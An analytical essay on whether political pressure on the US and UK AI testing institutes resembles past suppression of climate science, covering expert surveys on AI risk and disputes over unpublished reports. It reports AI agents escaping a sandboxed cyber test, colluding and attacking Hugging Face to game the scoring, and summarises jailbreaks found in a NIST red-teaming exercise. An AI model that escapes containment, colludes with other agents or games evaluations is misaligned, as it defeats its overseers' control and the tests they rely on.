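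In early 2026, CAISI asked companies for advice on securing AI agents, which are models that can carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, and began an initiative to develop standards for them. It has published almost nothing on societal effects. Its work on loss of control is more substantial than Lutnick's phrase "demonstrable risks" might have suggested. It has written about agents that cheat in tests, and its incident guidance of October 2026 deals with agents that get around their operators' controls. Lutnick's wording did not prevent this work because agents had already got around controls in practice, which made the danger demonstrable.

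Some of the official statements also turned out to be poor predictions of what the institutes would make public. Kyle said in Munich that Britain could not discuss its test results publicly and would share them with its allies. AISI has since published many of them. Lutnick's instruction to look for weaknesses in American systems has produced almost nothing in public.

Carvao (2025) called the new American name "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities" towards speed and competition. That is probably right about the administration's intentions, but the renaming doesn't explain CAISI's silence well. The gap in its reports on closed American models began about six months before the renaming, and the reported order to stop publishing came a year after it. Testing had continued through the change of government. Axios (2025) reported that in February 2025, when NIST staff feared dismissal,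 the institute was still examining frontier models for national security dangers and no company had withdrawn.

Both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names, so the renaming can't explain why the institutes later diverged. Britain's AISI had far more money than CAISI, its American counterpart, and ministers who let it publish. When Axios reported the planned American name in 2025, it suggested that NIST's resources would reveal more about the administration's priorities than the name would. CAISI's budget has been flat since then, which supports that view.

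## What does the lack of an agreed scientific view on AI risk change?

Outsiders could recognise the White House's climate edits as distortions because scientists had already agreed on the main finding. AI experts have no comparable agreement about AI's worst dangers, so someone who checks an official text against expert opinion may find that almost any wording matches some expert's view.

### How researchers measured the climate consensus

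In *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013), Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues rated whether 11,944 abstracts of papers from 1991 to 2011 endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming. Of these, 66.4% took no position, 32.6% endorsed the view, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% were uncertain about the cause. The often-quoted 97% is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position.

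An abstract that doesn't mention the cause of warming is weak evidence of doubt, because there is no need to restate the cause in a paper on, say, cloud measurements. Cook and colleagues checked this by inviting authors to rate their own papers. The authors rated only 35.5% of the papers as taking no position, and 97.2% of the rest as endorsing human-caused warming.

In *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) randomly sampled 3,000 of 88,125 climate papers published since 2012 and found four sceptical ones. They then searched the whole set for words that sceptical authors tend to use and found 28 sceptical papers. Their figure of more than 99% is higher than Cook's mainly because they divided by all the papers, including those that took no position. Counted that way, Cook's sample also gives about 99%.

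*Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2016) points out that Cook's team did not test for systematic differences between raters and left many abstracts unaccounted for. But Richard Tol, an economist who had criticized the study, also wrote that he had "very little reason to doubt that the consensus is indeed correct", which Cook's team quoted in their reply, *24 errors*. Other methods gave similar results. A 2009 survey of Earth scientists, for example, found 97% agreement among those who actively published climate research.

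The IPCC reviews the literature and uses defined terms for degrees of confidence. In 2001 it said that greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the previous 50 years' warming, meaning roughly a two-in-three chance or better. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence on the warming "unequivocal". Readers could therefore compare the doubt Philip Cooney added to official documents in 2002 and 2003 with the uncertainty the IPCC had already stated.

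The consensus among climate scientists is about what caused past warming. They agree less about future warming. For decades, the IPCC estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by roughly 1.5 to 4.5°C. But scientists had published that range and the reasons for it.

### What AI experts believe

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has polled authors from leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on the October 2023 survey, in which 2,778 of them took part. One question was how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalysed the 1,321 answers and found a mean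 of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The median answer to the same question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

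Forecasters with strong records of predicting world events are much less worried than AI experts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, asked 88 of these "superforecasters" how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 0.38%, compared with 3% among the AI experts in the same study. The institute now surveys specialists repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The median expert on the panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, Portfolio reports. Experts therefore disagree about how capable AI will become as well as how dangerous it will be.

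Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the main prize in computing, for work that made modern AI possible, also disagree about the risk. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him and Bengio, who has compared the present course to "playing Russian roulette with humanity". According to Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), LeCun thinks the chance is effectively zero.

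Some of the estimates in the table below come from Field, and others from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

| Researcher | Estimate | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe |
| Geoffrey Hinton | About 10% | Everyone killed within a decade |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Extinction within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, no date given |
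| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99% | Existential catastrophe |

These figures can't be meaningfully averaged because their terms differ too much. Hubinger's and Williams's estimates might even be compatible if Hubinger thinks regulation or a slowdown is likely.

Experts agree more on the need to study and reduce AI's dangers than on how likely those dangers are. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety. Hinton and Bengio both signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which said that reducing the risk should be "a global priority" but gave no probability. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including researchers from universities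 and rival companies such as Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They evidently think it worth asking what would happen if AI rapidly improved itself.

Field found the same pattern in his survey of 111 AI experts. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The experts' views clustered around two pictures of AI, as a controllable tool or as an agent that might resist control.

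### Problems with the surveys

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted for its surveys took part in 2023, and about 10% in 2024. Grace and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates in 2023, and that only about a tenth of respondents had thought extensively about AI's effects on society. Committed campaigners therefore probably didn't dominate the sample, but most respondents weren't specialists in the question either. AI Impacts thinks the latest survey under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who publish less at conferences than they used to.

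Other samples have the opposite problem. Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI, has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Palisade found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Field recruited most of his safety researchers through a single fellowship programme. A news site's October 2026 poll, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, had only 103 respondents. About 30% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and nearly half expected AI's long-term effects to be good.

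The wording of survey questions also changes the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by a failure to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question, although the general question includes every such case. The surveys also include questions about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when every occupation could be automated. The 2024 survey's forecasts were 2042 for the first and 2098 for the second, although the two sound like nearly the same event.

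The main question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. Headlines often leave out disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes coverage in January 2024 that reported the result as a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to critics that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the method. The survey authors do not claim that AI researchers are good forecasters, and they treat the answers as one piece of evidence.

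AI researchers also name different dangers when asked an open question. In a separate study of more than 4,000 of them, only 3% gave existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with the AI Impacts result, because someone can give catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation this year.

Asking a chatbot for the expert consensus would make matters worse. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between only 3.5% and 15.8%. He concluded that the models were probably repeating their training data, including published surveys, and might give the impression of a consensus that does not exist among humans.

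### Three kinds of claim about AI risk

The term "AI risk" covers very different kinds of claims, and experts disagree about some much more than others. Some claims are about how well a model does a defined task under stated conditions. When AISI and CAISI reported how far the Chinese model Kimi K3 got in a simulated attack, anyone with the same model and test could check the result. Testers still argue about such figures, because a model may score higher with better tools or more attempts, and success against a simulated network doesn't guarantee success against a defended one. But these are disputes about method, like the one over how to estimate Arctic temperatures.

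Observed misbehaviour is what models have done against their instructions or their operators' wishes. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment during a cyber test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI invited to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and how to trick it.

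Experts can agree on those facts and draw different conclusions. The incident may be an early sign that capable agents will work together against human wishes, or it may show only that developers trained agents to score well and then put them in a badly sealed test. Christopher Summerfield and his AISI colleagues had raised similar doubts about earlier research on scheming by AI models.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe go beyond anything testers have observed. There are no past cases from which to calculate a rate, so experts rely on arguments about how future systems will behave. A test result can make a forecast more or less plausible, but experts who accept the result may still disagree about the forecast.

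| Kind of claim | What could settle a dispute | How far experts agree | Nearest climate equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured ability | Repeating the test on the same model | Largely, once they accept the test | The global temperature for 2005 |
| Observed misbehaviour | Logs and repeated experiments | Largely on what happened, less on what it implies | A damaging storm and the argument over what caused it |
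| Forecast of catastrophe | Little before the event | Hardly at all | Distant sea-level rise, though known physics constrains it |

Most of what AISI and CAISI publish falls in the first row. An official who reports that a model completed a simulated attack is in much the same position as a climate scientist reporting a temperature. An official who predicts that AI will escape human control has no such measurement, and the climate precedent is a poor guide to how the public will judge a dispute over that prediction.

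### When is an edit fair?

Suppose a CAISI scientist writes in a draft report that a model completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts. The scientist also predicts that models like it will escape human control within ten years. A White House editor changes the first statement to "the model may be able to complete the attack" and the second to "such models may escape human control".

The first change hides a result, which could be proved from the test log. The second makes the sentence more accurate, because very few AI researchers consider such an outcome certain. Cooney also changed "will" to "may", but the statements he edited rested on an agreed body of evidence. Outsiders who obtained both drafts of the CAISI report would have a strong case against the first change and almost none against the second.

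If the editor weakened the prediction because it embarrassed the president, that would still be suppression in the sense used here, even if the new wording was better. But correcting a real defect is not suppression, and when scientists disagree, an editor can claim that any confident forecast is defective. A government that wanted to alarm the public could use the same excuse to delete an official's doubts about catastrophe.

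Outsiders who can't judge any single edit can still check whether the edits lean in one direction. Nearly all of Cooney's edits made warming sound less certain or less caused by humans. An honest editor working on a contested subject would sometimes remove a caveat and sometimes add one. Dozens of changes in the direction a minister preferred would be suspicious even if each was defensible alone, although outsiders would need the drafts to count the changes.

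Outsiders can also catch an editor who misdescribes the disagreement itself. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs with AISI staff as its secretariat, is the closest equivalent to an IPCC baseline. An advisory panel with members from 30 countries guides it. Under its rules, the report should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel*.

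The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, recorded that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to need attention. The second edition, published in February 2026, concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. An official document claiming that scientists had dismissed the danger, or that they expected it, would contradict these reports. But the reports can't be used to show that an editor has moved an official's forecast from one respectable position to another.

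### Finding or personal opinion?

When Hansen said in 2005 that his views were his own, reporters could still compare them with the IPCC's. An AI official who gives a probability of catastrophe has less support. In July 2026, Transformer named Paul Christiano as one of CAISI's technical staff. In September, he said he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Geoffrey Irving, who gave the estimate of about 50%, joined AISI in 2024 to lead its research.

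Both men know the field well and deserve a hearing, but reports of their remarks do not tie either warning to a particular government test. A journalist could easily find an equally eminent researcher who disagrees. A minister who called such a warning a private opinion would be right, and a manager could reasonably ask staff not to present personal estimates as the institute's view. Many researchers would also be unsympathetic. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of researchers thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

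An official who said "we measured this, and my manager removed it" would be making a different complaint. An inspector could check it against files without deciding who is right about extinction. Official warnings are therefore more convincing when they keep the test result separate from the forecast, even though the forecast makes the result alarming.

Secrecy makes it harder for the public to decide which experts to believe. A CAISI tester who has seen dozens of unpublished evaluations may be much better placed than an outside professor to judge how dangerous the next models will be. If the tester can't cite those evaluations, the public hears only one more risk estimate between zero and 99%, without the evidence behind it.

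### James Hansen in 1988

Climate scientists spoke out before there was a consensus. On 23 June 1988 Hansen told a Senate committee that the greenhouse effect was changing the climate, and that he was 99% confident that recent warming was not a chance fluctuation. The IPCC first met that November. It wrote in its first report, in 1990, that the observed warming might be largely natural, and that it did not expect unequivocal detection of the greenhouse effect for a decade or more.

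Many of Hansen's colleagues expected greenhouse gases to warm the planet but thought he had overstated what the data already showed. In 1989 *Science* headlined an article on the dispute "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". If officials had waited for agreement, the public would have heard his warning years later. His experience supports the view that experts need not wait for consensus before raising an alarm.

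In May 1989, the White House's Office of Management and Budget edited the written testimony Hansen was due to give to a subcommittee led by Senator Al Gore. It added a passage describing his conclusions as estimates from evolving computer models, not reliable predictions. Hansen warned Gore in advance and disowned the passage at the hearing. The White House admitted making the change and blamed an official well below the top of the budget office.

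The content of this edit was hard to condemn, since the IPCC attached many caveats to its own projections a year later. The edit was objectionable because it attributed claims to Hansen that he didn't believe, so the case could be decided by asking whether he had agreed to the text. The same test would work for an AI official's testimony or signed paper, but less well for a report issued in an institute's name, because no single author has the standing Hansen had to disown a sentence.

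Hansen and his colleagues had also published their temperature record and the results of their climate model, so critics could examine the evidence and dispute specific points. Because the evidence was public, scientists could reach agreement, and over the next 13 years new observations and better models moved the IPCC from its caution of 1990 to "likely".

Researchers can't reach agreement using evidence they haven't seen, such as most of CAISI's results on closed American models. Officials who withhold test results can therefore prevent agreement and then cite the lack of it as a reason to discount their own experts. This is a serious objection to treating disagreement about AI as independent of what officials disclose.

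But publishing more results would mainly help experts agree about what models can do and how often they misbehave. It would help less with forecasts, which concern systems that nobody has built yet. The median answer on catastrophe doubled between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, but answers still varied widely. No large survey has yet tested whether events such as the Hugging Face attack have brought experts closer to agreement.

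### John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin

A dispute over radiation shows what can happen when government scientists disagree with their employer about a risk that experts still dispute. John Gofman, a physician and nuclear chemist, led biomedical research at the Livermore laboratory in California, where Arthur Tamplin also worked. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, paid for their work. American guidelines at the time allowed the public an average radiation dose of 170 millirem a year from sources other than medicine and nature.

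In October 1969 Gofman and Tamplin argued that if the whole population received the permitted dose, it would cause about 17,000 extra cancers a year. They soon raised the figure to about 32,000 and called for a limit at least ten times lower. The commission replied that nuclear plants exposed the public to only a tiny fraction of the permitted dose, and that the two men had overestimated the harm from low doses. Both objections had some merit. Nobody could observe the effect of such low doses directly, so scientists had to extrapolate from people who had received much higher ones.

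After Gofman and Tamplin dissented, Tamplin lost most of his staff, and Gofman lost support for his research and left Livermore in 1973. Both called this retaliation, but the laboratory's managers denied it. Because experts were divided, the managers could present the cuts as a judgement about the quality of the work, and outsiders had trouble proving otherwise.

The federal government asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence. The Academy's panel reported in November 1972, using data on survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan and on patients who had received radiation treatment. It estimated that exposure at the permitted level would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most probably about 6,000. This was well below Gofman and Tamplin's revised figure, but the panel agreed with them that the existing limit was unnecessarily high. The commission had already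 proposed in 1971 to hold exposure near new power reactors to about 1% of the limit for individuals.

To be useful, Gofman and Tamplin needed an independent body that could examine the same evidence and publish a range. They did not need a consensus, or even the right number. A similar body could review AI's measured abilities and observed misbehaviour if it had access to the results. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are less suited to such a review because they have no equivalent of the radiation panel's records of people who had been exposed and had died. Time is also a problem, because the review of radiation limits took about three years and companies now replace their leading models within months.

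### What has the UN panel produced?

The United Nations has created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which might eventually take on this role. It has 40 members from 37 countries, and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are its co-chairs. Members serve three-year terms and are independent of governments and companies, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

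The main product so far of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026 and presented to governments in Geneva the following week. It covers seven areas, including the science of AI and its effects on jobs, human rights and children. The panel plans shorter briefs on fast-moving issues and a fuller report for a second meeting in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page.

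Ressa told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The included findings fit the three kinds of claim described above. On measured abilities, the panel reported that the complexity of the tasks models can complete has been doubling every few months, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*. On misbehaviour, it found growing evidence that AI agents sometimes violate instructions, and a lack of reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems.

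On catastrophe, Bengio said only that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its abilities grow. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, which quotes him, lists the panel's main warnings, none of which includes a probability. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could accept his statement as easily as someone who puts it at 50%.

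The panel also described a dilemma that Hansen's critics would have recognised. If governments wait for solid evidence before regulating AI, they may act too late to prevent harm. Bengio has said that climate change left decades to respond and that AI may not.

A panel that reports only what most experts accept offers little help to an official whose forecast has been watered down, because the forecast would probably not meet that standard. It could do more for an official whose test result has been suppressed, by stating what kinds of evidence governments ought to publish and noticing when they stop. But the panel found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. It will therefore need results from the few organisations that can, including AISI, CAISI and the companies, and its reports will lack any results that CAISI withholds.

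## Which recent events at the AI institutes do resemble climate suppression?

Three American events since late 2024 resemble parts of the suppression of climate science, though no official is known to have rewritten a CAISI or AISI finding as Philip Cooney rewrote climate reports. NIST never published a finished study of weaknesses in AI systems. The White House forced out a new CAISI director within days, and his successor left after three months. In autumn 2026, the White House began bringing the centre's senior officials under its own supervision.

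### The unpublished red-teaming report

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. In autumn 2024 NIST ran a red-teaming pilot with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers chose testers through an online qualifying round. Any adult living in the United States could enter, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make three language models produce unwanted output in everyday roles, for example by getting a meal planner to give harmful advice about food.

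The best scorers then went to a computer security conference in Arlington, Virginia, held from 24 to 26 October. Kennedy and colleagues write that the organisers chose them from the top 30, while The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports about 40 participants. Four companies had volunteered their products. Meta offered its language model Llama, and the other three were Anote (which makes a platform for building AI models), Synthesia (which generates video avatars) and Robust Intelligence (a security firm that is now part of Cisco).

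The participants worked in two teams. They had to make the products fail in six categories of risk from NIST's guide to generative AI, AI 600-1, and then judge whether the guide was useful for this work. They found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards. Llama, for example, explained how to join terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other products gave away personal data or helped to plan cyberattacks. Participants also found some of the guide's categories too vague to apply, a finding NIST could have used to improve the guide.

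NIST never published the report. In August 2025, several people familiar with the matter told *Wired* that officials had held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. In *unofficial publication*, a post on a Williams College blog, one of the participants confirms that the group's report documented its attacks and never came out. The participant doesn't give a reason, but reminds readers that it was January 2025 and invites them to "draw your own conclusions".

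The evidence that NIST withheld the report is therefore good, but the evidence about motive comes from people *Wired* did not name, and they did not all agree. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had shifted its focus to weapons of mass destruction, in which case officials may simply have lost interest in the report.

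If *Wired*'s main sources are right, withholding the report was suppression as defined here, which doesn't require an order from above. The danger of publishing is a poor reason to withhold all of it, since journalists have described the results without giving readers a working attack, and NIST could have done the same. The companies have also had two years to fix the problems.

President Biden was in office until 20 January 2025, so the people who shelved the report may have been his appointees, or career staff guessing what the next government would dislike. Such a guess would have been only partly right. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for this kind of testing, but it also told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its risk framework, and the participants had tested for disinformation, among other things.

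In a close parallel from climate research, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention called off a conference on climate and health planned for February 2017. It did so in December 2016, after Donald Trump had won the election but while Barack Obama was still president. Georges Benjamin of the American Public Health Association, a partner in the event, called this a strategic retreat. He, Al Gore and others then held a shorter meeting in Atlanta without the agency. Anyone could invite the same speakers, but NIST controlled the report containing the 139 attacks.

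### What the former NIST employee compared

A former NIST employee, also unnamed, told *Wired* that it had been very difficult to publish similar studies even under Biden, and likened this to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. The remark describes the years before Trump returned to office.

This is one former employee's impression, and the record from those years is mixed. NIST issued AI 600-1 in the summer of 2024, and CAISI published its two reports on closed American models late that year, while Biden was still president. The former employee may have meant research on social harms, which officials had more reason to think Republicans would attack. If so, staff had begun to anticipate political trouble well before the election. The tobacco part of the comparison fits less well, because cigarette companies did most of the concealing. It better matches AI companies'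 control over test results.

Outside participants have been cautious too. In a paper presented at the same conference a year later, Kennedy and colleagues describe the Arlington exercise but attribute it to Humane Intelligence and "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", and they list none of the 139 attacks. They do name NIST when they discuss the online qualifying round. A confidentiality agreement might explain the difference. The University of Colorado, by contrast, issued its news release on Arctic sea ice under its own name.

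### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the government. It had refused to loosen its safeguards on using its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, and in February the Pentagon effectively blacklisted it, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

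A few days after Burns started, the White House abruptly asked him to resign. Some officials believed the feud with Anthropic was the reason, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Transformer reported that he lasted four days and was removed partly because the administration disliked Anthropic.

The government's version is milder. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, an article for the conservative news site the Daily Signal, Mitchell (2026) reported that the Commerce Department picked someone else while Burns was still completing his onboarding. A Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The Daily Signal first wrote that Burns would leave CAISI, then corrected the article. Both versions might be true, since a new director can spend the first week on paperwork.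 But Mitchell's sources say the Commerce Department made the decision, while the others say the White House did.

The department did not cite a conflict of interest as the reason for replacing Burns, although that could have been a respectable one. CAISI tests Anthropic's models, and Burns had recently worked at the company. But the conflict was obvious from his employment history before anyone offered him the job. The government also did not avoid Anthropic altogether. Mitchell notes an Axios report that the National Security Agency was using the company's Mythos Preview model at the time.

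NASA's press office tried to restrain James Hansen because of what he had said about the climate, whereas Burns had been at CAISI too briefly to produce a finding, and it was apparently his former employer that counted against him. A better climate parallel is Robert Watson, the atmospheric scientist who chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In February 2001 a lobbyist for ExxonMobil asked the Bush White House in a memo whether the United States could have Watson replaced. In April 2002 the administration backed Rajendra Pachauri of India, who defeated Watson by 76 votes to 49. American officials said they favoured a chair from a developing country.

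With both Watson and Burns, a government replaced the person in charge, left the existing science alone, and gave an official reason that was vague or at least incomplete. But ExxonMobil wanted Watson out because it disliked the message of his panel's reports, while no company is known to have asked for Burns's removal. If accounts of the decision are right, the administration rejected Burns to punish a former employer.

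This could distort CAISI's findings in a way that the climate cases don't prepare outsiders to look for. After April, a tester who found an Anthropic model safer than feared would have been giving the White House good news about a company it was fighting. Climate officials wanted reassuring findings, but an administration in a dispute with one AI company might want alarming findings about that company's models and reassuring ones about its rivals'. No tester has said this happened, but the possibility matters because two months later the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on security grounds, and the public has never seen what CAISI found when it tested one of them.

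### Chris Fall's three months

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had no comparable tie to an AI company. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had worked at the Office of Naval Research. A Commerce spokesman said he would bring "the scientific leadership needed" for CAISI to evaluate frontier models.

Fall resigned in July. A Commerce spokesperson confirmed his departure, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting director, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. The administration did not explain why Fall left, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

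Fall is not known to have given a public reason for resigning. He may well have left because his office was being ignored, though he might also have left for family reasons or a better job. During his three months as director, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, and CAISI's tests seem to have had little effect on the decision to restrict Mythos and Fable. Also in July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws across federal agencies. It named the Commerce Department among the participants, but not CAISI.

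His departure is therefore weak evidence of suppression, though it made CAISI easier to control. Raman also has to run all of NIST, and an acting director has less authority than a permanent one to resist instructions from the White House. The vacancy would have this effect whether or not it was deliberate, so outsiders can't infer the motive from the effect.

### Supervision by the White House

On 12 October 2026 The Information, citing a White House official, reported that the White House planned to bring in three senior CAISI officials, who would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarises the article. The White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where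 the White House made AI decisions. A senior Commerce official said that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal.

Four weeks later, the Associated Press published *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two anonymous former government officials told the AP that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They did not describe a formal transfer. The White House did not answer the AP's questions about CAISI and instead sent a statement about its new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates AI policy. According to both reports, supervision was moving to the White House. The October report is the better evidence because a serving official explained the plan. Neither makes clear whether the three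 officials actually moved.

Critics told the Associated Press that officials might now alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, objected more broadly that the administration was treating model safety as a security matter requiring secrecy, to the detriment of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Defenders of the change argued that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

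The defenders have a good argument, because scientists are not much better off when nobody consults them than when somebody edits their work. Britain's AISI also supports their case, since it is close to the prime minister and still publishes unflattering findings.

But the defenders' argument depends on the new supervisors letting CAISI publish, and Cairncross reportedly told it to stop. Both men's offices have also been unwilling to release records about the government's testing framework. The White House could get CAISI's advice and still protect its findings by writing down who may delay a report, for how long, and on what grounds. An informal arrangement has no such limits. It may also leave fewer documents than Cooney's edits did, because a supervisor can discourage a paragraph in a meeting before anyone drafts it.

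Supervision has since become harder to follow. On 19 November administration officials said that Cairncross was leaving. A person familiar with the change said that Trump had supported firing Cairncross for lacking the credentials for the job, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Kirsten Davies has been nominated to succeed him. Until the Senate confirms her, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is doing the job while also leading the Super Intelligence Force, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*.

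If the October plan survived Cairncross's departure, some of the government's civilian AI testers now report to Clayton, the head of American intelligence. He may not interfere with their findings, but he oversees agencies that keep most of their work secret. If the testers stopped publishing without explanation, it would look more normal under him than under the director of a measurement laboratory.

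### How well do the five conditions fit?

The table scores how closely the circumstances of each event match those of the climate cases.

| Condition | NIST's red-teaming report | Burns and Fall | White House supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional standing | Partial: an old agency, but a pilot programme | Poor: neither man had time to build a position | Poor: no statute says whom CAISI must answer to |
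| Independent evidence | Partial: anyone can attack Llama again, but the other products belong to their makers | Not relevant: no finding was in dispute | Poor: few outsiders can repeat CAISI's tests |
| Openness | Partial: participants could talk, but the report stayed private | Partial: the departures were public, the reasons were not | Poor: most details come from unnamed officials |
| Scientific agreement | Close: others can check whether an attack works | Not relevant | Close for test results, poor for forecasts |
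| Legal protection | Partial: outside participants had no government job to lose | Poor: Hansen kept his post, and Burns did not | Poor: the Associated Press's sources feared for serving staff |

The red-teaming report fits best. It contained results that others could check, and it became known much as the climate disputes did, when people involved went to a journalist. The comparison is weaker on timing. Hansen's complaint reached the *New York Times* within weeks, while the NIST report stayed out of the news for about seven months. Meta could also have changed Llama in that time, although anyone who kept the 2024 version can still try the attacks.

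Burns's removal resembles the suppression of climate scientists mainly as a warning to others. Most people with the skills to test frontier models have worked for a company that makes them, or would like to. A prospective recruit now has to consider whether a dispute between the White House and a former employer could end the job. NASA's scientists, by contrast, faced pressure over what they told the public, which they could control.

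The strongest argument that the precedent fits rests on the events of 2026 taken together. In about six months, the White House gained a role in managing CAISI, forced out the director the Commerce Department had chosen, stopped the centre's reports and planned to take in three of the centre's senior officials. Staff at a climate agency treated this way would have expected the government to suppress their next unwelcome finding.

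The same events also fit a struggle over who controls AI policy. Lutnick reportedly invited the White House to get involved, the quarrel with Anthropic was about military contracts and surveillance, and the president then dismissed one of the officials who had gained influence. All of that could have happened without anyone objecting to a test result. A memo or draft showing such an objection would settle the matter, and one could exist without outsiders knowing.

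### Is there a British equivalent?

The accounts of these American events describe nothing similar at AISI. The closest known British decisions are those that changed what AISI studies or where it sits in government, such as Peter Kyle's removal of bias from its remit. AISI has had an interim director since September 2025, but no report links the appointment to a predecessor being removed for political reasons. AISI doesn't publish a list of its unreleased work, so it could have a shelved report like NIST's without anyone outside knowing.

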